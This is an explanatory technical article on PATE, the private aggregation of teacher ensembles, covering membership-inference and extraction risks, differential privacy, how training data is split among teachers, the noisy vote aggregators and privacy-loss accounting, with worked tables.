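# PATE, the private aggregation of teacher ensembles, and the cost of using it on large language models

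## What PATE protects and the ideas it rests on

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) is a method for training a machine-learning model on sensitive records so that the finished model reveals very little about any one of them. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues introduced it in *Semi-Supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) and tested it mainly on images of digits. The data holder trains many models on separate parts of the data, has them vote on the answer to each of a set of questions, and adds random noise to the vote counts. The data holder then trains one more model on the results and releases only that model.

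### What a trained model gives away

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its weights, until its outputs fit the training examples. The adjusted weights capture general patterns but also store some particular examples. *Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2025) describes how the South Korean company Scatter Lab trained a chatbot on people's private KakaoTalk messages. The company had tried to remove identifying details, but the chatbot repeated memorised conversations to other users. Large commercial systems have the same weakness. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got it to output whole books almost word for word.

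Recovering text in this way is called extraction. Membership inference is a more modest attack, in which the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. It can still do harm. If a model was trained on records from an addiction clinic, an attacker who confidently infers that someone's record was included learns that the person was a patient.

The strongest membership attacks compare the target model with reference models, which the attacker trains on random subsets of similar data so that some have seen the record and others have not. The attacker measures how well each group predicts the record, and the target model's own score then suggests which group it belongs with. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models, using more than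 4,000 reference models, the largest with about a billion weights. The attack had only modest success when models trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data. Its area under the curve of true against false alarms, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, stayed below 0.7. Repeating data made the attack more accurate. Against one small model, its score rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the model saw half the data twice instead of all of it once.

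Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller and often private dataset, commonly involves several passes over the data, and the attacks on it do better. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that identified 66.3% of the training records of a fine-tuned GPT-2 while wrongly flagging 1% of the other records. The previous best method identified 17.5% under the same conditions. GPT-2 is small and old and the text came from Wikipedia, so the figure should not be applied to current models. But the attack takes little computation, since it requires no training and only two passes through a model for each record.

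What an attacker can do also depends on their access to the model. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes "black-box" attackers, who can only give a model inputs and read its outputs, from "white-box" attackers, who can inspect its weights. PATE aims to protect the training data against both, so it cannot depend on keeping the released model's weights secret or limiting how much the model is used.

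### Differential privacy

Blocking known attacks does not stop unknown ones, and even innocent-looking statistics can reveal private information about a person. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a company of 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000, hires one more person, and updates the average to $505,000. Anyone can work out that the newcomer earns $630,000. If the company had added random noise to both averages, the same calculation would not give a reliable answer. Cynthia Dwork and three co-authors proposed differential privacy in 2006 as a standard for how much noise is enough.

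The definition starts from two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, which are identical except for one record. Let M be any randomised procedure that takes a dataset and releases something: a statistic, a label, a trained model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

One record can raise or lower the probability of any outcome by at most a factor e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The smaller ε is, the less the output depends on the record. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the output ignores the data, so it is perfectly private but useless. The allowance δ covers rare failures of the main bound and should be far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) explain in *How to DP-fy ML* that in the worst case each record has a probability δ of being exposed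 outright, so the expected number of exposures is δn.

Suppose an attacker wants to learn whether a given person is in the data and already knows every other record. Only two datasets are then possible, one with the person and one without. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds after seeing the output are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition. At ε = 1 that ratio lies between 1/e and e (roughly 0.37 and 2.72), so an attacker who starts at 50% ends up between 27% and 73%. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, showed that a similar Bayesian guarantee holds when δ is above zero. The table gives the highest probability an attacker can assign to the person being in the data, ignoring δ.

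| Suspicion beforehand | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 23% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

The figures in the right-hand columns are worrying. The blogger Ted, in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, says things get "scary" at ε = 5, with the jump from 10% to 94%. Yet *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that practitioners consider values under 10 reasonable for machine learning and values under 1 strong. The defence of the larger values is that the definition assumes an attacker who knows everything except the one record, while real attackers know much less. That is plausible, but at ε = 10 the theorem guarantees almost nothing, so people's protection depends on the attacker's ignorance. *How to DP-fy Your Data* recommends running real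 attacks against a system as well as computing its ε.

The definition also limits membership inference. An attack that flags 1% of non-members can catch at most e^ε times 1% of members, plus δ. At ε = 1 that is about 2.7%. The attack on GPT-2 that caught 66.3% of members could not have caught that many if the model had been trained with ε below about 4.2. The same limit applies to extraction, because the inequality covers every possible output, including one that contains somebody's address.

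The first of two limits that matter for PATE is that the privacy guarantee applies to each record rather than each person. If one person contributed k records, a guarantee of ε for each record weakens to kε for that person, so ε = 2 becomes 40 for someone with twenty records. The guarantee weakens in the same way for a fact repeated in several people's records. The data holder can avoid part of this by treating everything from one user as a single record, but this usually requires more noise or more users.

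Differential privacy also does not stop anyone from learning general truths, because it limits only the harm that comes from taking part in a study. A study that links smoking to cancer may raise a smoker's insurance premium, but it would do so whether or not that smoker took part.

### Why losses add up, and when they stop

Suppose a data holder publishes two private answers about the same dataset, each with independent noise. The probability of seeing both answers is the product of their separate probabilities, so the factors e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ multiply, and the privacy parameter for the pair is ε₁ + ε₂. The δs also add. This property is called composition, and it means that every query uses part of a total privacy budget.

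Adding up the ε of each answer overstates the total privacy loss when there are many queries, because it assumes that every answer leaks as much as it can, always in the same direction. The advanced composition theorem accounts for the fact that random leaks partly cancel, but requires a slightly larger δ. One hundred answers at ε = 0.1 each add up to ε = 10, which Papernot and colleagues reduce to about 5.8 with advanced composition, at δ = 10⁻⁵. They reduce it further by taking account of how strongly their models agreed, and most of PATE's appeal depends on this step.

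The second property, post-processing, is that further computation on a differentially private output causes no additional privacy loss, as long as it doesn't use the private data again. If a function g is applied to the output, the result lies in a set S exactly when the output lies in the set of values that g sends to S, and the definition of differential privacy already bounds the probability of every such set. Anyone can therefore train a model on differentially private answers, copy it, publish its weights or query it a billion times without increasing ε.

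### The design of PATE

PATE relies on these two properties. The data holder splits the private dataset into disjoint parts and trains a separate model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers then vote on labels for a separate set of unlabelled, non-sensitive inputs, such as public images. For each input, a rule called the aggregator adds random noise to the vote counts and returns the label with the highest noisy count. After a limited number of these answers, the data holder trains a student model on the public inputs and their noisy labels, and releases only the student. By composition, the total privacy loss depends on how many questions the teachers answered. By post-processing, using the student adds nothing to that loss. The teachers have no privacy protection, since they are trained in the ordinary way and may have memorised much of their data, so the data holder must keep them secret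 or delete them.

PATE's privacy protection depends on training each teacher on a disjoint part of the data. Changing one record can then affect only the teacher trained on the part that contains it. The analysis allows that teacher to change completely, but it still has only one vote, so at most one label loses a vote and another gains one. Noise on the scale of a few votes can hide this difference, and if 200 out of 250 teachers agree, neither the noise nor the changed vote is likely to alter the winner. If the same record went to ten teachers, it could move ten votes, and the noise would have to grow to match. The same is true if one person's records are spread over ten parts, so what counts as a record has to be decided before the data is split.

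This also makes the guarantee easy to explain, which Abadi and colleagues say was one of the starting points for the work. If a hundred models trained on separate sets of pictures all label an image as a cat, almost anyone can see without a proof that the label does not depend on any one picture, though the mathematics is still needed when the vote is close.

The idea of splitting data and combining the answers is older than PATE. In 2007, Kobbi Nissim and colleagues published a general version called sample-and-aggregate, which computes something separately on disjoint subsets and then combines the results privately. In 2010, Manas Pathak and colleagues took classifiers that different parties had trained on their own data and securely merged them into one, hosted by a trusted third party. In 2016, Jihun Hamm and colleagues came closest to PATE with a scheme that transferred the knowledge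 of many local models to one differentially private model. Their privacy guarantee held only for a restricted class of student models, in practice little more than logistic regression, a simple linear classifier.

Papernot and colleagues removed that restriction. Their student receives only the winning label, not the full vote count, and it needs few labels from the teachers because it also learns from unlabelled public inputs. They also added the tighter accounting for votes on which the teachers agree. Their proof doesn't depend on how a teacher or a student learns, so either can be any kind of model, which later made it possible to try the method on language models.

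### The main alternative: noisy gradient training

Most private machine learning takes another route, DP-SGD, the differentially private form of stochastic gradient descent. In ordinary training, the computer repeatedly draws a small batch of examples, calculates for each the gradient (the change to the weights that would most quickly reduce the error on it), and moves the weights by the average. DP-SGD alters this step in two places. It shrinks any example's gradient whose length exceeds a limit C down to that length, so that no example can pull too hard, and it adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C before averaging:

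update = (1/B) · (sum of clipped gradients + N(0, σ²C²I)),

where B is the batch size and σ sets the amount of noise. Each step is then a private release with a known cost, composition adds up the costs over the whole run, and post-processing covers the finished model. There is one model instead of hundreds, and no need for public inputs. In exchange, the method has to handle each example's gradient separately, which is slow, and it needs large batches and careful tuning to keep the noise from swamping the signal. It also reaches into the training algorithm itself, which Abadi and colleagues compare to "open-heart surgery", whereas PATE leaves training alone and works only with the votes. The two remain the usual choices: *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) names them together as the frameworks for generating private synthetic data.

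### Terms for language models

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are usually words or fragments of words, and the fixed list of them is the model's vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in GPT-2. The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. In PATE, a teacher that recognises handwritten digits makes one choice among ten labels for each image, whereas a teacher that writes a paragraph chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, perhaps a hundred times in a row. Each choice that the teachers vote on may use some of the privacy budget.

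A language model is first pre-trained on an enormous collection of general text, which is slow and expensive. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. It can change all of the model's weights, or freeze them and train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. Many adapters can share one frozen base model. A prompt is the text that the model receives when it is used. It may contain instructions, worked examples or private records, and it changes no weights. A PATE teacher can be a complete fine-tuned model, an adapter, or a frozen model with a prompt built from one part of the private data. In each case, the privacy guarantee covers only the data that the holder divided among the teachers, and not anything the base model memorised in ordinary pre-training.

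## Splitting the data, training the teachers and taking a noisy vote

### Choosing what to protect, and splitting by it

Before training any teacher, the data holder has to decide whether the privacy guarantee should cover a single record, everything from one person, or everything from a household or a hospital. Ponomareva and colleagues, in their guide to synthetic data, count this among the most important questions in designing a private system. The decision constrains how PATE splits the data, because all the data in one protected unit must go to the same teacher.

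Grouping records this way requires no extra noise. The privacy analysis already allows for one teacher changing completely, so a person with twenty records in one part can still change only one vote, and the ε that holds for a single record also holds for that person. The same applies to everything in a part, so if a hospital trains one teacher on all its patients' records, the guarantee covers its entire archive.

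A larger unit makes each teacher's data less varied. *Private-kNN* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports this problem with Market1501, a set of photographs of people labelled for 30 bodily attributes. The private portion showed only 750 people, and splitting it by person among 300 teachers left each teacher with around 40 images of two people. Before any noise was added, a single teacher was right 71% of the time, compared with 92.1% for a model trained without privacy.

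How the data holder assigns people to parts also matters. If the data holder sorts a list of people and cuts it into 250 equal slices, deleting the first person moves someone across every boundary, and all 250 teachers may change. A safer method is to use a fixed secret function that turns each person's identifier into a part number, so that adding, removing or rewriting one person's data affects only one teacher. Swapping one person for another can still affect two, because the newcomer may land in a different part. Consistent with this, *DPMLBench* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that a guarantee of ε for adding or removing a record is a guarantee of 2ε for replacing one.

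Mühl, Rinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Individualized PATE*, worked out what happens when the parts overlap. In the worst case, all u teachers that share a record switch their votes together from one label to another. They measure the cost in Rényi differential privacy, a version of the definition whose losses add up simply over many queries. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, one vote costs at most

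u² · α / σ²,

where α is a parameter of the definition called its order. Ten copies therefore make each query a hundred times as expensive, which becomes an increase of between ten and a hundred times after conversion to ε. To keep the original cost, the data holder would have to make σ ten times larger. If σ was 40, it would become 400, which is more than the total number of votes from 250 teachers.

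Mühl and colleagues also used this relation. They gave each person's records to a number of teachers proportional to the ε that person allowed, so the records of people who accepted weaker privacy went to more teachers. In one test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 34% of the records had a budget of ε = 1, 43% had ε = 2 and 23% had ε = 3. Ordinary PATE has to apply the strictest budget to everyone, and it produced 365 labels before the budget ran out. The version with copied records produced 1,333 labels that were about as accurate. A second version, which kept the parts disjoint and gave more weight to the votes of teachers whose data had looser budgets, produced 1,312.

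Accidental copies are harder to handle, especially in text. An email sits in the sender's mailbox and in every recipient's, so splitting the data by person gives copies to several teachers. The ε then holds for each mailbox, but a secret in an email to ten colleagues could change eleven votes. The data holder can assign whole conversations to one teacher, unless they overlap so much that all of them would have to go to the same teacher. Removing duplicates before the split also helps. But if the data holder keeps only the first copy of each text, deleting that copy brings back the second one in another teacher's data, so two teachers change instead of one.

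The data need not be split at random. Papernot and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that PATE also works when the data is already divided for legal or commercial reasons, and that each owner can train a teacher in isolation by a different method. The privacy proof still holds, but teachers trained at hospitals with different patients are likely to disagree more often than teachers trained on random samples of one population, and disagreement narrows the vote margins PATE relies on.

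### How many teachers

The gap is the number of votes by which the leading label beats the runner-up. The noise has to hide one changed vote, so the amount needed is the same with 10 teachers as with 1,000. The gap grows with the number of teachers, so the same noise changes the winning label less often in a larger ensemble.

In the 2016 experiments on MNIST and SVHN, a set of house numbers cut from street photographs, the average gap stayed above 60% of the number of teachers as the ensemble grew to 250. The table uses a gap of exactly 60%, a single rival label, and the Laplace noise of scale 20 that Papernot and colleagues used (the formula is given below).

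| Teachers | Gap in votes | Chance that noise changes the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 43% |
| 100 | 60 | 6% |
| 250 | 150 | 0.13% |

With ten teachers, the noise makes the answer nearly random, while with 250 it hardly matters. But dividing MNIST's 60,000 training images among 250 teachers leaves each with only 240. Papernot and colleagues measured how much this reduces the teachers' accuracy.

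| | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all the data | 99.18% | 92.8% |
| Average single teacher out of 250 | 83.86% | 83.18% |
| Noisy vote of 250 teachers | 93.18% | 87.79% |

Voting recovers much of the accuracy lost by splitting the data, because teachers trained on different images make partly different mistakes. If their mistakes were fully independent, a vote among 250 teachers that are each right 84% of the time would almost never pick the wrong digit, even with this noise. The ensemble was still wrong on nearly 7% of MNIST images, so many teachers must have failed on the same images, and adding more teachers of the same quality would not correct those errors.

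How many teachers the data can be divided among depends on the task. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, which are much harder to tell apart than digits. Zhu and colleagues calculate that 250 teachers would get 200 images each, almost as many as on MNIST, and put the resulting accuracy below 50%.

The choice of model also matters. Wei and colleagues tested PATE with VGG, an image network with about 129 million weights, and its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. On CIFAR-10 it stayed there even at ε = 1,000, where the noise is negligible, so the teachers must have had too little data to learn from. The test was harsh because they trained on only part of each dataset and left out the confidence check described below. Still, data holders who see poor labels can check for the same problem by turning off the noise in a trial they keep private.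 If the labels stay poor, adding teachers will make them worse because each teacher will have less data.

An ensemble can be much larger when data is abundant. In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) used Glyph, a collection of about 65 million images of 150 printed symbols. They tried 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 teachers, so each teacher's share fell from 650,000 images to 13,000. Across this range, more teachers gave a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy. The main results used 5,000 teachers, which required training 5,000 networks. Some symbols in Glyph were five times as common as others, and at least 10% of the labels were wrong.

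When Mühl and colleagues copied records to get more training data, they faced the same choice between giving each teacher more data and adding teachers. Adding teachers helped more, because the existing ones were already good enough and the extra votes made the counts steadier.

If the leading label is ahead by a fraction g of the votes, the gap with n teachers is g·n votes. Doubling n therefore widens the gap unless g falls by half or more. For example, an ensemble of 250 with g = 0.6 has a gap of 150 votes, so an ensemble of 500 needs g above 0.3 to have a wider one. The data holder should also check accuracy, since teachers trained on too little data can agree on a wrong answer. Trying several values of n on the private data and keeping the best one leaks a little information, which Wei and colleagues chose to ignore when they tuned their systems. Tuning on a public dataset of similar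 difficulty avoids this leak.

The number of available institutions sometimes limits the number of teachers. *CANAL* (2026) describes a PATE-style system for outlining regions in medical images, in which each teacher represents a hospital and the noise is added to the teachers' internal features instead of to votes. With K teachers, one record can shift the result by at most 2/K, so the noise shrinks as K grows. When one fixed dataset was divided among the teachers, quality rose steeply up to K = 3, then flattened as each teacher's smaller share of the data offset the gain from lower noise. *CANAL* uses three teachers because usually only a few hospitals can join under a data-use agreement. Three would be too few for voting at the noise levels above, since even a unanimous result leads by only three votes.

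### Voting without splitting the data

Zhu and colleagues designed Private-kNN to avoid the trade-off. It replaces the teachers with the private records themselves. For each public input, the algorithm finds the k most similar private records, and each votes for its own label. The algorithm then adds noise to the vote counts, as in PATE. Adding or removing one record can change at most one of the k neighbours, so a record has about the same influence as one teacher. Private-kNN trains no model on the private data, so the data holder can set k at 300 or 800 without dividing the data into smaller shares.

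The method depends on a good measure of similarity. In the first round, Zhu and colleagues compared images by a handcrafted description of their edges. They then trained a student on the resulting labels and used its internal features to compare images in the second round. This raised the accuracy of the neighbours' labels on SVHN from 82.5% to 94.4%, among the queries that passed the confidence check.

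Private-kNN also searches only a random sample of the private records for each query. Most records are absent from a given sample and cannot affect that answer, which reduces the privacy loss roughly with the square of the sampling rate. PATE cannot do this because its teachers are trained on all the records before the first query. On SVHN, with 3% of the records in each sample, the student matched PATE's best accuracy of 91.6% at ε = 0.49 instead of 4.96. On CIFAR-10, it reached 70.8% at ε = 2.92, using features from a network trained on a related public dataset, while PATE did not exceed 50%.

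The two methods in these comparisons protect different things. In Private-kNN, a person with twenty similar photographs may supply twenty of the neighbours, each with a separate vote. On Market1501, Zhu and colleagues report 89.2% accuracy for Private-kNN at ε = 1.38 and 85.6% for PATE at ε = 1.41. They split PATE's data by person, so its guarantee covers all of a person's images, while Private-kNN's covers one image at a time. Much of the accuracy gap in that test came from PATE's stronger protection.

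Wei and colleagues found that Private-kNN worked about as well with the large VGG network as with smaller ones, although its results on CIFAR-10 were poor with all of them. *Private Prediction Strikes Back!*, a 2023 paper on private nearest neighbours, refines the method by giving every record its own privacy budget. A record takes part in votes until it has used up that budget. This version beat Private-kNN on four image and language tasks at ε between 0.5 and 2. It suits classification, where similar records tend to share a label. Generating text one token at a time offers no such obvious set of neighbours, and the ensemble of teachers remains the usual starting point for that task.

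### LNMax: the original vote

For an input x, let n_j(x) be the number of teachers that choose label j. Returning the label with the highest count would be accurate but not private. If two labels are tied or one vote apart, a single teacher can decide the outcome, and an attacker who knew all the other votes could read that teacher's vote from the answer. The 2016 aggregator, later called LNMax, adds independent noise to each count before comparing them:

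LNMax(x) = argmax_j { n_j(x) + Lap(1/γ) }.

Here argmax_j means the label j that makes the expression largest, and Lap(1/γ) is a random draw from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/γ, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. A smaller γ means more noise and better privacy (one sentence in the 2016 paper reverses this). Papernot and colleagues used γ = 0.05, which gives a scale of 20 and an ε of at most 2γ = 0.1 for each query.

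Write j* for the label that leads before noise, and Δ_j for its lead over label j. The chance that LNMax returns anything other than j* is at most

Σ_{j ≠ j*} (2 + γΔ_j) / (4·exp(γΔ_j)).

Each term is the chance that one particular rival overtakes the leader. When there are several rivals, the sum of the terms is an upper limit on the chance that any of them does. For a gap of 150 votes, γΔ is 7.5 and the term is 9.5 / (4·e^7.5), or 0.13%, as in the table above. For a gap of 10, γΔ is 0.5 and the chance is 38%.

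The counts stay secret even after the noise, because publishing them would reveal more about the teachers than the student needs.

### GNMax: Gaussian noise

The Laplace distribution produces large values fairly often. That matters little with ten labels, but every extra label brings another draw of noise that might carry it past the leader. In 2018 Papernot and colleagues wanted to classify 150 symbols, so they changed to Gaussian noise, whose extreme values are much rarer:

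GNMax(x) = argmax_j { n_j(x) + N(0, σ²) }.

A rival that trails by Δ votes wins if its noise exceeds the leader's noise by more than Δ. The difference between two independent Gaussian draws is itself Gaussian, with variance 2σ². Proposition 7 of the 2018 paper follows directly:

Pr[GNMax(x) ≠ j*] ≤ ½ · Σ_{j ≠ j*} erfc(Δ_j / 2σ).

The complementary error function, erfc, measures the area in the tails of a bell curve. It equals 1 at zero and falls quickly. The formula is exact when there is a single rival. The next table applies the formula to 250 teachers and σ = 40, the settings Papernot and colleagues used for MNIST.

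| Votes | Gap | Gap / 2σ | Chance that noise changes the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 to 40 | 170 | 2.125 | 0.13% |
| 165 to 85 | 80 | 1 | 7.9% |
| 130 to 120 | 10 | 0.125 | 43% |

The noise rarely changes the result when one answer has a clear majority, but it makes a close vote nearly a coin toss. Privacy requires this because one person's data could have decided a close vote.

One passage in the 2018 paper greatly overstates the advantage of Gaussian noise over Laplace noise. For a gap of 4σ, it gives the chance of losing the true winner as about e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, for LNMax and e⁻¹⁶, or about one in ten million, for GNMax. The paper's own Proposition 7 gives ½·erfc(2), or about 0.23%, for GNMax. The error comes from squaring the ratio of the gap to σ, which is 4. The ratio inside erfc is half as large, so the exponent should be about −4 instead of −16.

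A fair comparison also has to use equal amounts of noise. A Laplace distribution with scale b has a standard deviation of b√2. When both kinds of noise have the same standard deviation and the gap is four times as large, the formulas give a 0.67% chance of spoiling the label with Laplace noise and 0.23% with Gaussian, a ratio of about three. The ratio grows with the gap and exceeds 5,000 at eight standard deviations, but by then neither kind of noise spoils many labels.

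It also matters more when there are more labels. Suppose that 250 teachers choose among 150 symbols and each of the 149 rivals trails the winner by about 190 votes. If the noise added to each vote count has a standard deviation of 40, the chance that the winner changes is at most about 6% for Gaussian noise and 39% for Laplace noise. These limits add up each rival's chance of overtaking the winner, so they would be far larger for a language model's vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Text generation therefore requires wider gaps or a shorter list of candidates.

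On Glyph, with 1,000 teachers and 4,000 queries, GNMax had a lower privacy loss than LNMax at every level of label accuracy. In *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether another shape of noise would do better still. They ran PATE using noise with density proportional to exp(−|x|^β/σ), which is Laplace at β = 1 and Gaussian at β = 2, for values of β from 1 to 4. Gaussian noise did as well as any other shape or better, but the choice had only a small effect on accuracy. They used a newer numerical method of privacy accounting, so some of the large difference reported in 2018 may have come from how that paper calculated privacy loss. Changing the shape of the noise further seems unlikely to improve PATE much.

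### Confident-GNMax: refusing close votes

Close votes are bad in two ways. The label is likely to be wrong, and the privacy cost is high because one teacher could plausibly have changed it. Confident-GNMax therefore checks how many votes the leading label has before answering:

- if max_j n_j(x) + N(0, σ₁²) ≥ T, return argmax_j { n_j(x) + N(0, σ₂²) };
- otherwise, return no answer.

The student is trained without the inputs that fail the check. The check needs its own noise, because failing it also reveals information about the private data. Without noise, if the count were exactly at the threshold, a single vote would determine whether an answer appeared.

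The check uses privacy budget on every query, but the GNMax step uses it only on queries that pass, which is why σ₁ is much larger than σ₂. Papernot and colleagues advise setting the threshold T between 0.6 and 0.8 times the number of teachers. For 250 teachers on MNIST, they used T = 200, σ₁ = 150 and σ₂ = 40.

With so much noise, the threshold is far from a sharp line. If the leading label has v votes, the query passes with probability

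½ · erfc((T − v) / (σ₁√2)).

| Votes for the leading label, out of 250 | Passes with T = 200, σ₁ = 150 (MNIST) | Passes with T = 300, σ₁ = 200 (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 63% | 40% |
| 200 | 50% | 31% |
| 150 | 37% | 23% |
| 100 | 25% | 16% |

The check makes queries with weak agreement less common among the answers but doesn't exclude them. With the MNIST settings, a query whose leading label has only 100 votes still passes a quarter of the time, and a unanimous one fails more than a third of the time. If the runner-up has 90 votes to the leader's 100 and the query passes, the GNMax step picks a label other than the leader at least 43% of the time. At least 11% of all queries with this split therefore end with an answer that was not the teachers' first choice.

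The SVHN threshold of 300 looks stranger because it is higher than the number of teachers, so a query can pass only if the noise raises its vote count. The threshold still works because a higher count makes a query more likely to pass, but the system has to ask many more questions to get the same number of answers. Papernot and colleagues used the same settings on Adult, a set of census records, and found all these values by trying many combinations.

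Less noise would make the check sharper but increase the privacy loss. With σ₁ = 40 and T = 200, a leader with 100 votes would pass only 0.6% of the time and a unanimous one 89% of the time. The worst-case privacy loss from a check, measured in Rényi differential privacy, is proportional to 1/σ₁², so it would be 14 times as large as with σ₁ = 150, even for checks that end in refusal.

More teachers solve this problem too, because the noise is then smaller relative to the number of votes. One Glyph run had 5,000 teachers, T = 1,000 and σ₁ = 500. A leading label with half the votes had a 99.9% chance of passing the threshold, while one with a tenth of them had a 16% chance. The threshold was a fifth of the number of teachers, well below the recommended range, so it mostly removed inputs with widely scattered votes. The teachers answered 10,762 of 12,000 queries.

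### Interactive-GNMax: skipping what the student already knows

Confident-GNMax can spend privacy on answers that teach the student nothing. Once the student recognises most sevens, another clear seven is of little use to it. Interactive-GNMax asks the student for its own prediction first, as a probability p_j(x) for each label, and compares this with the votes of all M teachers:

- if max_j { n_j(x) − M·p_j(x) } + N(0, σ₁²) ≥ T, return argmax_j { n_j(x) + N(0, σ₂²) };
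- otherwise, if the student's highest probability exceeds a set confidence level, return the student's own prediction;
- otherwise, return no answer.

Suppose that 230 of 250 teachers vote for "7" and the other votes are scattered. If the student gives "7" a probability of 0.9, the difference is 230 − 0.9 × 250 = 5 votes, and with the MNIST values of T and σ₁ the query passes the first check about 10% of the time. If the student gives "7" a probability of 0.2, the difference is 180 votes and the query passes about 45% of the time. The teachers therefore mostly answer queries on which they agree with each other and disagree with the student.

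Using the student's predictions in the comparison adds no privacy loss, because of the post-processing property of differential privacy. The comparison with the teachers comes first, so if they strongly disagree with a student that is confident and wrong, the system will usually correct the mistake before it can reinforce it. Some mistakes will still go uncorrected because the check is noisy.

An untrained student has no useful predictions to compare, so Papernot and colleagues start with Confident-GNMax and switch to Interactive-GNMax later. On Glyph, they used 5,000 teachers and set T = 3,500, and the teachers answered roughly 3,400 of 6,000 queries in the first round. They then sent 10,000 more queries through Interactive-GNMax. Over the two rounds the teachers answered 4,341 queries, fewer than half as many as in the run with Confident-GNMax alone, and the student was about two percentage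 points less accurate than in that run.

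## Computing the privacy loss from the teachers' actual agreement

### A bound that ignores the votes

The simplest way to account for the teachers' answers is to charge the same amount for each one. A changed vote moves two counts by one each. With LNMax, each move can alter the probability of an outcome by at most a factor e^γ, so every answer is (2γ, 0)-differentially private, however the teachers voted. For T answers, advanced composition gives

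ε = 4Tγ² + 2γ·√(2T·ln(1/δ)).

At γ = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the two terms for 100 answers are 1 and 4.80, which add up to the ε of 5.80 mentioned earlier. For 1,000 answers at the same γ and δ = 10⁻⁶, the terms are 10 and 16.6, so ε is 26.6, which Papernot and colleagues give as about 26.

Both figures are far too pessimistic when the teachers mostly agree, because one changed vote would then hardly ever alter the answer.

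### The moments accountant

To turn this observation into a smaller ε, Papernot and colleagues used the moments accountant, a way of tracking privacy loss that Martín Abadi and six co-authors introduced in 2016 for DP-SGD. It starts from the privacy loss of a particular output o, which compares how likely that output is under two neighbouring datasets:

c(o) = ln( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] ).

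The output is random, so the loss is random too. The (2γ, 0) bound records only the largest value the loss can take. The moments accountant also takes account of how often large losses occur, by computing

K(l) = ln E[exp(l·c)]

for several values of l, called moment orders. A higher order gives more weight to rare, large losses. The K values of successive answers add up, and the total converts to an ordinary guarantee:

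ε = min over l of ( K(l) + ln(1/δ) ) / l.

For LNMax, K(l) is at most 2γ²·l·(l + 1) however the teachers vote, which is 0.36 at γ = 0.05 and l = 8. With this bound, 100 answers give ε = 5.3 instead of 5.8, so changing the method lowers ε only a little unless the calculation also uses the votes.

They enter through q, an upper limit on the chance that the aggregator returns anything other than the leading label. The 2016 paper proves (as its Theorem 3) that

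K(l) ≤ ln( (1 − q)·[(1 − q) / (1 − e^(2γ)·q)]^l + q·e^(2γl) ).

The first term covers the case where the leading label wins. Changing one record can raise the chance of some other result from q to at most e^(2γ)·q, so the leading label's probability falls from 1 − q to no less than 1 − e^(2γ)·q. When q is small, the ratio of these two probabilities is close to 1, so returning the leading label causes almost no privacy loss. The second term covers every other label. Returning one of these may cause the full loss of 2γ, but this happens with probability at most q. As q approaches zero, the whole expression approaches ln 1 = 0.

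The formula is valid only when q is below 1/(e^(2γ) + 1), which is 0.475 at γ = 0.05. For each query, the accountant uses the smaller of this bound and the bound that does not depend on the votes.

### One query worked through

Suppose that 205 of 250 teachers vote for one label and 5 vote for each of nine others, with γ = 0.05. The leader is 200 votes ahead of each rival, so γ times the gap is 10. By the formula for LNMax in the previous section (Lemma 4 of the 2016 paper), the chance that one particular rival overtakes the leader is

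(2 + 10) / (4·e^10) = 0.000136.

Nine rivals give q = 0.00123. At moment order 8, the two terms in Theorem 3 are

- 0.998774 × (0.998774 / 0.998645)^8 = 0.9998
- 0.00123 × e^0.8 = 0.0027.

The terms add up to 1.0025, whose logarithm is about 0.0025. The bound that ignores the votes is 0.36 for the same answer, about 140 times as large.

The table repeats the calculation for closer votes. In the last three rows, the other eight labels receive no votes.

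| Votes | q | Bound computed from the votes | Amount charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205, with 5 for each of nine rivals | 0.0012 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 165 to 85 | 0.033 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| 140 to 110 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 130 to 120 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

The reduction shrinks quickly as the gap narrows and disappears at about 30 votes. For the near tie, Theorem 3 gives a looser bound than ignoring the votes, so the accountant adds the full 0.36. When the gap is already around 200 votes, widening it by another 20 reduces the amount added by a factor of about 2.5.

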